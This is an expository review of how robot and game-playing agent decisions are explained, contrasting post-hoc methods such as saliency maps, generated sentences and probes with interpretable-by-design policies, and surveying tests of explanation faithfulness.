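# Explaining robot decisions after the fact versus building robots on representations people can read

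## What it means to explain a robot's decision

Many robots now act through neural networks that engineers train on examples instead of programming line by line. Such a network can steer a car or move an arm without even its builders knowing why it made a particular movement. Researchers either leave the robot as it is and explain its decisions afterwards, or build it to decide using quantities people already understand, such as the distance to an obstacle.

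### A robot stops in a corridor

Suppose a delivery robot is rolling down an office corridor. A person steps out of a doorway and the robot stops. The robot's sensor input, here a camera image, is the observation $o$, and its response, here stopping, is the action $a$. The robot's *policy* is the function that turns observations into actions, $a = \pi(o)$. A policy usually has two steps. The robot first computes a *representation* $\phi(o)$, the quantities on which it bases its decision, and then uses those quantities to select an action. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, a review of more than 100 papers on robot learning, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023) write the second step as $\pi(a \mid \phi(o))$, the probability of each action given the representation.

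The representation can be nearly anything. At one extreme, $\phi$ changes nothing and the robot works directly from pixels. A designer can instead write a list of features, such as distance to the nearest person, speed, and battery charge, or a neural network can learn a long vector of unnamed numbers during training. An *end-to-end system* is a single network trained to turn sensor data into actions, with no human-readable stage required in between. A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, is a neural network that takes images and an instruction in words and outputs robot movements or a driving path.

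Someone who asks why the robot stopped might get any of at least four accounts. For each, we can ask whether it could be false without any change in the robot's behavior.

They might get a *saliency map*, a heat map over the camera image that is bright where the pixels most affect the output. In the corridor, the bright patch sits on the person. This account can be false. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) proves that for any classifier, it is possible to construct another with the same training, validation and test error whose heat maps show whatever its maker likes. A policy that chooses between "stop" and "go" is effectively a classifier, so two corridor robots could stop for the same people at the same moments but have quite different maps. Even a correct map shows only where the relevant pixels are, not what the network did with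 them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes a picture of a dog for which the map supporting "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map supporting "transverse flute".

A robot that stops in a corridor might give the explanation "I stopped because a person was in my way." Typically, a second network writes this sentence after training on sentences written by people. For *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues asked online annotators to watch dashcam videos and explain the driver's behaviour as a driving instructor would. They concede that nobody can collect human explanations of what a controller was "thinking", so the training sentences record what a sensible observer would say. If the robot had in fact stopped for a reflection on the polished floor, the stop would have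 looked the same, and the network could easily have written the same sentence. Kim and colleagues use the word *rationalisation* for a justification after the fact, and *introspective explanation* for one that draws on the controller's internal state.

A specialist might explain the corridor robot's stop by reading the network's activity with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's internal numbers. Suppose a probe recovers "person nearby" from the robot's representation almost every time. The representation then contains that information, but the information may not be why the robot stopped, because a network can carry information that plays no part in its output. Elazar and colleagues, in *Amnesic Probing* (2020), cite earlier work in which probes recovered linguistic properties that the model's task had never required. Barez, Wu and colleagues, in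 *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on networks' internal mechanisms, still urge care about what one can conclude from the mere presence of information.

Or they might get a rule: the person is 0.4 m away and the limit is 0.5 m, so the robot stops. If the program uses this rule to trigger the brakes, the rule is the actual reason for the stop. With a limit of 0.3 m, the robot would have kept moving. But the rule's inputs can be wrong. A neural network probably estimated the distance from a camera image, and the "person" may be a coat stand, in which case the rule gives the true reason for a mistaken stop. Either way, it doesn't explain how the network got 0.4 m from the pixels. If an end-to-end network controlled the robot and a screen only displayed the rule, the rule would be no more reliable as an explanation than the sentence.

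### Post-hoc explanation and interpretability by design

A *post-hoc explanation* comes from a separate step that somebody runs on a finished policy. With $E$ for the explainer and $e$ for the explanation:

$$a = \pi(o), \qquad e = E(\pi, o, a)$$

The explanation $e$ does not affect the action $a$. The robot would act the same way if $E$ were removed, so an error in the explanation does not show up in the robot's behaviour. The heat map, the sentence and the probe all work this way.

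A policy is *interpretable by design* if its action depends only on readable quantities $c = (c_1, \dots, c_k)$:

$$c = g(o), \qquad a = h(c)$$

A person must be able to follow $h$, and the image must affect the action only through $c$. In the corridor, $c$ is a single number, the distance $d$, and $h(d)$ is "stop" when $d < 0.5$ and "go" otherwise. When $c$ is a layer of named values inside a neural network, that layer is a *concept bottleneck*. $g$ may be as opaque as any other network.

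*TREX* (2026), a paper on explaining agents that learn by trial and error, uses "intrinsic" for what this report calls "by design". The usual intrinsic forms are decision trees (series of questions in which each answer determines the next question) and short programs. The paper also separates local explanations, which concern a single decision, from global ones, which describe an agent's overall behaviour. The question about the corridor calls for a local explanation. Bobu and colleagues also make interpretability part of the design process. They propose making the robot's representation resemble the one people use for the same task, which they call representation alignment.

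Some VLAs fall between the two forms. They write *reasoning text* before they output an action, so the text could help cause the action, but it isn't necessarily a cause just because it comes first.

### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of explanations that people often confuse. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. It can have either quality without the other. In the case of the polished floor, "A person was in my way" is highly plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think this combination may be the worst. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. The robot's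 explanation does similar but less serious harm when a technician reads it and closes the ticket, and the robot keeps stopping at reflections.

Asking people to rate explanations therefore cannot measure faithfulness, because raters who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Showing that people work better with explanations than without them does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would perform better, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

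*People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) reports that people judged explanations more satisfying when the prompt had asked for the purpose of a vehicle's behaviour than when it had asked what would have made the behaviour different. An engineer who tuned a sentence generator on such ratings would get talk of goals and intentions, whether or not the controller contained any. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats persuasiveness as an incentive of the explainer, and concludes that pursuing it in AI is an ethical issue.

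How much faithfulness matters depends on why somebody wants the explanation. The ethical reason is that people need to know the rationale for a decision to question and challenge it, a point *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* makes about algorithms generally. The safety reason is that engineers cannot repair a fault whose cause they do not know. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-driving car that crashes when its vision system malfunctions, with no indication of why. The legal reason is that European data-protection law restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on people. Many read it as granting a right to an explanation, though Rudin finds it unclear whether that explanation must be faithful.

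### The intervention test

Researchers use experiments to test whether an explanation is faithful, because opinions cannot settle the question. In an *intervention*, they change one thing, leave the rest alone, and see whether the robot's action changes.

To test a heat map, one changes a patch of the image. If the bright patch on the person matters, painting it over should set the robot moving, and painting over a dark patch should make no difference. Jacovi and Goldberg describe this procedure, called erasure, and two measures that generalise it. *Comprehensiveness* is how far the output shifts when one removes the parts that the explanation ranks highest. *Sufficiency* is how far those parts alone produce the output. To test the generated sentence, one changes the corridor by sending the person away but keeping the reflection, then sees whether the robot still stops.

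Internal activity needs more care, and the method comes from research on language models. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets it out in four steps, with the example of whether a model uses syntax to predict the next word. Carried over to the corridor robot, they run as follows:

1. Check that the network's activity contains the information "person nearby" at all.
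2. Remove that information and see whether the robot gets worse at stopping.
3. Remove the same amount of random information from the activity and compare, because almost any damage to a network will make it somewhat worse.
4. Put the information back and see whether the stopping recovers.

A probe alone covers only step 1. The removal also has to be precise. The 2025 paper replaced the original work's removal procedure with two newer ones because cleaner removal was expected to give clearer results.

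Policies that are interpretable by design have to pass the same test. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it. They cite attention mechanisms, parts of a network that weight its inputs. Researchers had treated the weights as built-in explanations until experiments cast doubt on that. The corridor robot is easy to check by overwriting 0.4 with 0.6 inside the program. If the robot stays put, information is reaching the brakes by some other route.

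A negative result needs interpreting because erasure assumes that the parts of an input contribute independently, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg decline to endorse. If a person and a yellow wet-floor sign are both in view, and either would be enough to stop the robot, erasing one changes nothing even though both matter. A positive result holds only for the cases tested. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation method will be strictly faithful on every input, since an explanation approximates the model and so loses information. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or within a given region of inputs.

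### Rudin's argument, and what a readable model costs

Rudin draws a harsher conclusion from the same imperfection. In a 2019 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, she argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should stop explaining *black boxes* and use interpretable models instead. A black box is a model that is too complicated to follow or that a company keeps secret.

She uses "explanation" to mean a second model $m$ that is supposed to reproduce most of what the black box $\pi$ does. If $m(o) = \pi(o)$ for every observation $o$, then $m$ would be readable and do everything $\pi$ does, so nobody would need $\pi$. If $\pi$ is still needed, $m$ must differ from it on some observations. If the two agree 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and a user looking at one explanation can't tell whether it is one of the wrong ones.

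A model can match a system's outputs while relying on different information. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history correlate with race, so a model can use race to imitate the score even if the score itself never uses it. Rudin considers it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race beyond those correlations. Similarly, a model could predict that a robot in a corridor will stop whenever there is a shadow on the floor. People cast shadows, so the model would be right most of the time, even though the robot may never have used shadows to decide.

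Rudin's deduction is sound for explanations meant to stand in for the whole policy, but it has less force against more limited ones. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, give the example of a counterfactual explanation, which names a change in the input that would have changed the output. One such explanation is that the robot would have gone on if the person had been standing at 0.6 m. A separate algorithm finds these statements after the fact, but they are true of the model's behaviour, as anyone can confirm by running the policy on the altered input. They are also partial, and reveal little about what the robot will do in the next corridor. Rudin has therefore shown that a post-hoc account cannot be simple, complete and always right, but it can still be right about a single stop.

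She also claims that a readable model often predicts as well as an unreadable one. A list of three if-then rules that uses age, sex and number of past offences predicts rearrest in data from Broward County, Florida, about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and interpreting the results and correcting the data brought larger gains. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, interpretable models did as well as black boxes with explanations. She argues more generally that when many different models fit the data almost equally well, this large set of good models (the *Rashomon set*) probably includes a simple one.

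All of these cases involve tables, where each column means something by itself, whereas a single pixel from a robot's camera means nothing. Pratesi, Guidotti and Sokol, in *Black Box Explanation vs Explanation by Design*, object that nearly all transparent models sacrifice performance and that they cannot be used effectively on images or text. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* likewise replies to Rudin that such models cannot adequately represent many real problems. Rudin limits the strong form of her claim to structured data with meaningful features. For vision, her 2018 paper has one worked example, a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with typical parts it has stored, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. Its accuracy is approximately that of the ordinary network it was derived from. Three years later, Rudin and colleagues cited several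 more vision systems and held that interpretability does not reduce accuracy even on the hardest image benchmarks.

Driving down a corridor differs from naming a bird because a robot that learns by trial and error gathers its own data, and each action affects what it will face next. As of 2021, Rudin and colleagues knew of no general, well-performing interpretable method for agents controlled by deep networks. One system they discuss, which expresses its policies as readable programs, did slightly worse than the neural policies it was meant to explain, and could not take raw images without an additional component to extract facts from them. In the corridor robot, $g$ turns the image into a few named numbers, so $h$ works on something like a table, and Rudin's evidence applies to it. We cannot tell from her results on tables whether a few named numbers are enough to drive on, and the disagreement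 seems to be about that.

### Transparent models that still need explaining

If the corridor robot ran on a decision tree with ten thousand branches, anyone could print the tree out, but nobody would understand it. Sokol and Vogt use the large decision tree to argue that transparency is necessary for comprehension but doesn't guarantee it. People misread even trees small enough to take in, often assuming that the question at the top is the most important one, which it need not be. Even a simple model is hard to understand if its inputs mean nothing to people. A short weighted sum of unnamed network activations, for example, is as opaque as the network. An algorithm can still explain a single decision of the large tree by extracting the few conditions that governed it. This is an explanation after the fact, but Sokol and Vogt count it as guaranteed to be truthful because the algorithm reads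 it off the model's own structure.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, find a problem with explaining even much smaller models. They show that the path leading to a decision tree's output, which is the natural explanation to give, can contain any amount of redundancy. They define a proper answer to "why?" as a set of features that guarantees the output whatever values the other features take, and that loses this guarantee if any feature is dropped. In one of their examples, a tree for tic-tac-toe positions, two of the five input features suffice. A corridor robot's tree might check battery charge, then the time of day, then distance, and output "stop" at 0.4 m whatever the first two values were. Someone reading the path would include the battery among the reasons. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev think people will mostly fail to spot such surplus conditions, and they compute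 the minimal sets by machine, which is fast in practice for trees and rule lists.

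## Heat maps of what game-playing and driving agents look at

A policy that works directly from pixels lacks the traceable path of a decision tree, so researchers turned to saliency maps. Much of the early work used Atari 2600 games, where the agent receives only the screen image and a researcher can easily rerun any frame.

### Blurring one patch at a time

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, worked with agents that had learned by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error with the game's points as reward. The agent's network takes the current frame, shrunk to 80 by 80 grey pixels, and keeps a memory of earlier frames. It outputs one number for each possible action, and the higher the number, the likelier the agent is to take that action. The map for a single frame takes five steps:

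1. Run the network on the frame and record its outputs.
2. Blur a small round patch of the frame.
3. Run the network again, leaving earlier frames as they were.
4. Score the patch by half the sum of the squared changes in the outputs.
5. Repeat with a patch five pixels further on until the patches cover the frame, then colour the frame by score.

In symbols, let $I$ be the frame, $A(I)$ a blurred copy of it, and $M$ a mask that is close to 1 at the centre of the patch and fades to 0 around it. With $\odot$ for multiplication pixel by pixel and $\pi_u$ for the network's outputs, the altered frame $I'$ and the score $S$ are

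$$I' = I \odot (1 - M) + A(I) \odot M, \qquad S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \rVert^2$$

Suppose an agent is playing Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball to knock out a wall of bricks. Its outputs for "left", "right" and "stay" are 2.0, 1.0 and 0. When we blur the ball, they become 1.4, 1.2 and 0. The changes are 0.6, 0.2 and 0, and the score is half the sum of their squares, ½ (0.36 + 0.04 + 0) = 0.20. If blurring a patch of empty background changes none of the outputs, that patch scores 0. With patches spaced five pixels apart, the full map takes 256 reruns of the network.

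Greydanus and colleagues blur part of the image instead of covering it with a grey square, which would be simpler but would add new edges and a new colour that the network might react to. They describe the blur as making the agent less certain where the ball is.

Each score comes from a small intervention, so it accurately measures how this policy responds to this blur, but it shows little beyond that. Squaring removes the direction of the change, so the score would still be 0.20 if blurring the ball had raised "left" to 2.6 and lowered "right" to 0.8. The blur also changes only the current frame, leaving the network's memory of earlier frames intact. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the maps showed an agent attending to its own paddle and hardly at all to the approaching ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves against a predictable opponent.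 That may be right, but blurring one frame would also have little effect on a network that had already stored the ball's course in memory.

### Agents with a planted cue

The best evidence for these maps comes from an experiment in which the researchers knew in advance what the maps should show. Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame that encoded the move a strong expert agent would make. They trained one set of agents to imitate the expert with these hints. A control set was trained the same way but with random hints, so it had to learn from the game itself. Every agent reached at least the human baseline. The researchers could not tell the two sets apart by watching them play, but the difference was clear in the maps for all three games.

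They then showed 31 students videos of one cheating agent and one control agent playing Breakout, first without maps and then with them. The share of students who said the control agent had the more robust strategy rose from 35.5% without the maps to 58.1% with them, while the share who picked the cheating agent fell from 48.4% to 25.8%. In both cases, 16.1% could not tell. With the maps, 67.7% correctly named the hint pixels as the cheating agent's main source of information.

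In a group this small, the rise from 35.5% to 58.1% means 18 people picked the better agent instead of 11. The same people answered both times, so some of the change could come from a second viewing. Four in ten still picked wrongly with the evidence on screen. The cue was also easy to spot, since it sat at the top edge of the picture, away from the play. For the corridor robot, by contrast, the bright patch would be in nearly the same place whether the robot stopped for a person or for a reflection at the person's feet.

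### Scrambling the network

Many of the other methods for making saliency maps use the gradient, or a modified version of it, without altering the image. The gradient measures how much the output would change for a tiny change in each pixel. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) asked whether such maps depend at all on what the network has learned.

Adebayo and colleagues first replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the map at each stage. A scrambled network can no longer recognise anything, so a map that explained the original should change a great deal. Maps from plain gradients and a method called GradCAM did, but maps from two other methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, barely changed. In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels, which forces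 a network to memorise meaningless answers. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit for a network that had learned nothing general about digits.

They attribute this to edges in the image. An edge detector is a standard image-processing tool that uses no training and no model, yet it produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. People see the outline of a bird and take it as evidence that the network relied on the bird.

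*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's result depends on the images used. Guided Backpropagation passed on images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. So a failure on one dataset doesn't show that a method fails in general. A pass is also weak evidence, because it shows only that the map depends on the network in some way.

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) took the weight test that Adebayo and colleagues had run on image classifiers and ran it on agents for four games. They tested methods that alter the image and rerun the policy, and most passed. But the Greydanus maps changed little when the researchers scrambled the output layer, even though that layer most directly affects which action the agent takes. Using black patches instead of blurred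 ones made no real difference. When the researchers changed the formula to score only the action the agent had chosen, the maps' dependence on the output layer rose sharply.

### Maps for the chosen action

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) had already objected to the formula on those grounds in *Explain Your Move*. In their example, the chess program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it changes the value of every white move, so the Greydanus map marks it as important.

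The same fault can occur in the Breakout example. Suppose blurring another patch lowers all three outputs by 0.5, from 2.0, 1.0 and 0 to 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5. The agent's probability of choosing each action depends only on the differences between outputs, so the blur doesn't change its behaviour. But the patch's Greydanus score is ½ (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.375, nearly twice that of the patch over the ball.

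Puri and colleagues' method, SARFA, combines two quantities. The first, $\Delta p$, is the fall in the probability of the chosen action when one alters the patch. The second, $K$, is close to 1 if the other actions keep their standing relative to one another and drops towards 0 if the change reshuffles them. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low whenever either is low:

$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

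For the patch over the ball, the probability of "left" falls from 0.67 to 0.48, so $\Delta p$ is 0.18. $K$ is almost exactly 1, and the score is about 0.31. For the patch that lowers everything equally, $\Delta p$ and the score are both 0.

The researchers gave fifteen chess puzzles to forty experienced players, who solved 56.67% without a map, 72.41% with a SARFA map, and 40.84% with a Greydanus map. Puri and colleagues attribute the lower score with Greydanus maps to highlighted pieces that were irrelevant to the tactic. The results are good evidence that SARFA maps are useful, but weaker evidence that they are faithful. A map that marks the pieces involved in the winning move gives players a hint, and Jacovi and Goldberg warn against inferring faithfulness from this kind of improvement in performance.

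Huber and colleagues tested heat maps without human participants. They covered the whole frame, uncovered it bit by bit starting from the brightest part of the map, and measured how fast the agent's preference for its original action returned. SARFA did best at this overall. A simpler method that used plain black patches was better at finding the parts of the image the agent used to estimate how well the game was going. But both results depended on the map and the test covering pixels in a similar way. When the test covered the frame with random noise, random maps beat every standard method in two of the four games. A heat map of this sort shows how the agent responds to one kind of damage to the image, so whoever uses it has to decide which kind is relevant.

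Puri and colleagues also concede that removing things cannot show the importance of something absent. An empty file often matters to a chess move, and a clear stretch of floor is often why a robot keeps going.

### Moving the bricks

Even when a saliency map is correct, a person still has to interpret it, for instance by deciding that the agent is aiming at something or avoiding it. To see how researchers had been doing this, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers for *Exploratory Not Explanatory* and found 46 claims about agents, in 11 of the papers, that were based on saliency maps. Forty of the claims went beyond where the agent was "looking" and proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three were accompanied by any further experiment. Eight of the 46 came from Greydanus and colleagues' accounts of ordinary agents, including their interpretation of the Pong agent, and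 none of those eight had a further experiment.

Some of the claims would be hard to test. One paper reported that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it isn't clear what observation could disprove this. Atrey and colleagues suggest stating a claim in three parts: what is bright on the map, what the agent has supposedly learned, and what behaviour follows. They tested three claims of this form on agents they had trained.

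Atrey and colleagues also changed the intervention by using Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets a researcher move objects in the game and then draws a normal frame. Blurring a patch makes a picture that the game could never produce, and a network's response to such a picture may not mean much.

The first claim was about Breakout, where strong agents open a tunnel through the bricks and send the ball up it, so that it bounces along the top of the wall and scores quickly. The maps were bright at the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the brightness should follow the tunnel when it moves. But when the researchers slid the whole wall sideways, the tunnel grew dimmer on the map as it went left and brighter as it went right. Mirroring the wall, ball and paddle together did not restore the pattern either. The agent may have learned something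 about one part of the screen, but the map was not evidence that it had a general idea of a tunnel.

The second test used Amidar, a maze game in which the maps repeatedly highlighted the displayed score. One guess was that the agent used the score to keep its place in a memorised route. The researchers held the displayed score constant, made it count down from 3,000, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes affected how many points the agent earned, to differing degrees, but the brightness over the score changed little. On one type of map, the correlation between the change in points and the change in brightness ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The maps did highlight something that mattered to the agent, but they didn't show how or how much it mattered.

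In the same game, the link between an enemy's distance and its brightness on the heat map was weak and inconsistent over 1,000 frames. The link almost disappeared when the researchers moved enemies nearer or further away. People watching had mistakenly seen enemies light up as they came near, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for close ones.

None of the three claims held up. The survey's three better-supported claims had evidence from outside the saliency maps. For two of them, researchers had changed a game, for example by adding a pellet to a Pac-Man maze, and watched the agent continue its memorised moves. For the third, they suspected that an agent steering a submarine had not learned that it needed oxygen, so they ran it several more times and found that it mostly died of suffocation. Atrey and colleagues therefore call saliency maps exploratory rather than explanatory,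 because a map can suggest what to test but the test requires another method. Their agents had no memory and differed from Greydanus's, so the results do not establish what any earlier agent was doing.

### Which regions change the steering

*Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) describes a network that predicts steering from a camera behind the windscreen. An attention layer divides the image into 200 cells and multiplies the features in each cell by a weight. Colouring the image by weight gives an *attention map*. Unlike a Greydanus map, it shows numbers that the network uses to compute its output.

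A high weight on a region means only that the network passed that region on for further processing. Kim and Canny explain that the network will attend to trees and bushes where road signs often stand, and later layers may then ignore them. So they grouped each map into blobs, blacked out the blobs in the image one at a time, and checked whether the steering prediction got worse. They then deleted the blobs that made no difference. This removed 62% and 58% of the blobs on two sets of driving video, so more than half of what a passenger would have seen as the car's reasons had no detectable effect on the steering.

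The attention layer did not meaningfully reduce accuracy. On one dataset, the average error was between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees with attention, depending on a setting, and 2.54 degrees for a standard network without it. Like any test that removes one thing at a time, the filter would delete both of two lane markings if either alone was enough to keep the car straight. Kim and Canny also used recorded video, predicted only steering, and left out frames in which the car was almost stationary, so their maps do not explain why a car stops.

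### Rerunning the whole task

All these maps score the input one moment at a time, so they don't show whether a change in it affects the outcome of the task. A robot arm that briefly loses sight of a cup might move slightly differently and recover, or it might miss the cup several seconds later. Newer studies of VLAs damage the input, let the robot act on it, and record whether the robot finishes the task.

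The most thorough example is *IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, September 2026), which studied a VLA called OpenVLA-OFT on 30 simulated tasks. The model has four inputs: a camera watching the scene, a camera on the wrist, the robot's readings of its own position, and the instruction in words. The method starts from one successful run and splits it into phases, usually four or five, at the points where the robot's movements change character. Each input in each phase is a block. To remove a block, Kim and Park replace that input during that phase with something uninformative, such as an average image or an empty instruction, and rerun the task from the start. If the arm drifts off course, the later camera images reflect the drift.

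They credit each block using the *Shapley value*, a formula from game theory. They start with every block removed, restore the blocks one at a time in random order, and record how much each one raises the success rate. A block's value is its average increase over many orders. This helps in cases like the corridor robot's, where a person and a wet-floor sign are in view and either is enough to make it stop. Removing one at a time gives both a score of 0, because the robot still stops for the other. With the Shapley value, whichever is restored first gets the credit, so each scores ½.

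In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important input changed from one phase to the next. In one group of tasks, the wrist camera mattered most early and the robot's sense of its own position mattered most later. In another, the instruction was prominent at the start. A single map, or an average over the whole run, would not show these changes. Inputs also substituted for one another. Among pairs that seemed to overlap, the later input block added 2.5 percentage points to the success rate when the earlier one was intact and 8.2 points when it was missing.

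Kim and Park compared their ranking with one based on how much the robot's immediate action changes, which is close to what Greydanus and colleagues measured. They removed the top one to five blocks on each list and reran the tasks. The drop in success, summarised as one number, was 0.81 for their ranking, 0.67 for the immediate-action ranking and 0.28 for a random one. The simpler method of removing one block at a time from a full set scored 0.78, which was not clearly different from 0.81. The Shapley value did better in the opposite test, which keeps only the top blocks, but every method scored low on that test.

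The method takes a lot of computing time. With 20 blocks and the 128 random orders that Kim and Park used, one task needs 2,688 runs, which is practical in a simulator but hardly practical on a real arm. They tested one model, only in simulation, and defined the phases of each task from a single successful run. The result is also coarser than a heat map because it can identify the wrist camera but not a particular part of its image.

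Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis (2026), in *GRAF-VLA*, test heat maps over whole tasks. On 50 simulated tasks, the robot succeeded 18.8% of the time when they hid the 10% of image patches that their map ranked highest, and 65.8% of the time when they hid a random 10%. With patches chosen by raw attention weights, the best figure was 35.4%. The attention ranking did slightly better when they measured only the change in the robot's next planned movements, but the whole-task test is closer to what an engineer wants to know. On a second set of tasks, attention did better when few patches were hidden, so neither kind of map is better in every case.

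Their maps also highlight corners of the image that are unrelated to the task. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to the known tendency of such networks to store information about the whole scene in patches where little is happening. If they are right, the maps correctly show which patches the network uses, but they will mislead people who look in those corners for the reason behind a decision.

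Changing an input can also be a useful intervention. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed the instruction to name a different object in plain view. All the policies they tested still mostly went for the original object, both in simulation and with real robots. Under the original instruction, a heat map that was bright over that object would have looked like proof that the robot was following the instruction.

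Some researchers now feed the results of interventions back into training. *ActGaze* (2026) measures which image regions affect a VLA's actions and uses these measurements to teach the policy where to look.

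## Robots that describe their policies in sentences

A person looking at a heat map still has to put the reason into words, and Atrey and colleagues found that researchers often gave explanations they had not tested. Other systems produce the sentence directly. Some build it from a record of what the robot has done, and others learn how people usually explain such actions.

### From a record of behaviour to a sentence

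*Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) describes a system that lets people who work alongside robots ask "when do you do X?", "why didn't you do X?" and "what do you do when Y?". These people may learn little from a robot's control code even if they can read it, especially if the controller was produced by statistical training.

It does not need to open up the controller. According to *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020), a review of the field, the system learns which states the robot can be in, and what the controller does in each, from records of the controller running for real or in simulation. Answering "when do you do X?" then takes four steps:

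1. Label each recorded state with *predicates*, which are yes/no tests with a phrase attached. The test $d < 0.5$, for example, might have the phrase "a person is near".
2. Separate the states in which the robot did X from those in which it did something else.
3. Find the shortest logical formula that is true of every state in the X group and false of every other recorded state. A standard procedure for simplifying logic, the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, does this.
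4. Put the phrases for that formula into a sentence template, such as "I do X when …".

Suppose the corridor robot has three predicates: $P$ for "a person is near", $B$ for "my battery is low" and $D$ for "I am at the dock". The record contains all eight combinations:

| $P$: person near | $B$: battery low | $D$: at the dock | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | go |
| no | no | yes | go |
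| no | yes | no | go |
| no | yes | yes | stop |
| yes | no | no | stop |
| yes | no | yes | stop |
| yes | yes | no | stop |
| yes | yes | yes | stop |

The algorithm looks for "stop" rows that differ in only one column, because that column makes no difference to the pair. The last four rows merge in this way until only "person near" is left. The remaining "stop" row, with a low battery at the dock and nobody near, merges with the bottom row to give "battery low and at the dock". With $\lor$ for "or" and $\land$ for "and", the result is

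$$\text{stop} = P \lor (B \land D)$$

and the template turns it into "I stop when a person is near, or when my battery is low and I am at the dock."

*Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) adapts all three questions to teams of robots and gives a procedure for answering each. For "why didn't you?", the procedure compares the state in question with all the states in which the robot does take that action. Suppose the robot drives past with a low battery, away from the dock and with nobody near, and someone asks why it didn't stop. The shortest formula that is true of this state and false of all five "stop" rows is "not $P$ and not $D$", so the answer is "I didn't stop because no person was near and I was not at the dock." The answer leaves out the battery because it was already low.

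A robot can answer "What do you do when Y?" without a formula. In the simplest version, the system collects the states where Y is true and lists the robot's actions in them. Asked about a low battery, the corridor robot would answer "I stop or keep going", which is accurate but not very helpful. Boggess and colleagues instead report the most frequent relevant action. If this robot usually heads for the dock when its battery is low, the answer becomes "I am most likely to keep going", which leaves out that it sometimes stops for people.

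Hayes and Shah demonstrated their system on three kinds of controller: hand-written conditional rules, a table of action scores learned by trial and error, and a deep neural network trained the same way. They present the system as a way for non-experts to diagnose faults, but they only demonstrated it and did not measure how well non-experts did with it.

### Gaps in the record and in the vocabulary

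If every combination in the table has only one action, the finished sentence is right about every state in the record. People can also check it by rerunning the test that each phrase stands for. Boggess and colleagues similarly guarantee that every transition in the model behind their answers comes from at least one decision the policy made during sampling. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) consider template sentences typically clearer than free-form text, but restricted to a fixed format.

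The sentence is a guess for situations outside the record. If the robot has only been at the dock with a low battery, two of the eight rows are missing. The algorithm can fill them in whichever way gives the shortest formula, which is now $P \lor D$. The robot's answer becomes "I stop when a person is near or when I am at the dock", which implies that it stops at the dock even with a full battery, though nobody has observed this.

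Missing predicates cause worse problems. Suppose the robot also stops at reflections on a polished floor, but nobody has written a predicate for reflections. It stops at one when nobody is near, its battery is charged and the dock is far away. These conditions match the top row of the table, so that row now contains both "go" and "stop". Boggess and colleagues put a combination in the "stop" group if the policy ever stops in it, so the sentence now ends with "or when my battery is not low and I am not at the dock", which describes most of the robot's working day. No answer can mention the reflection because the system has no phrase for it, though such a nonsensical answer would at least alert a technician that something is missing.

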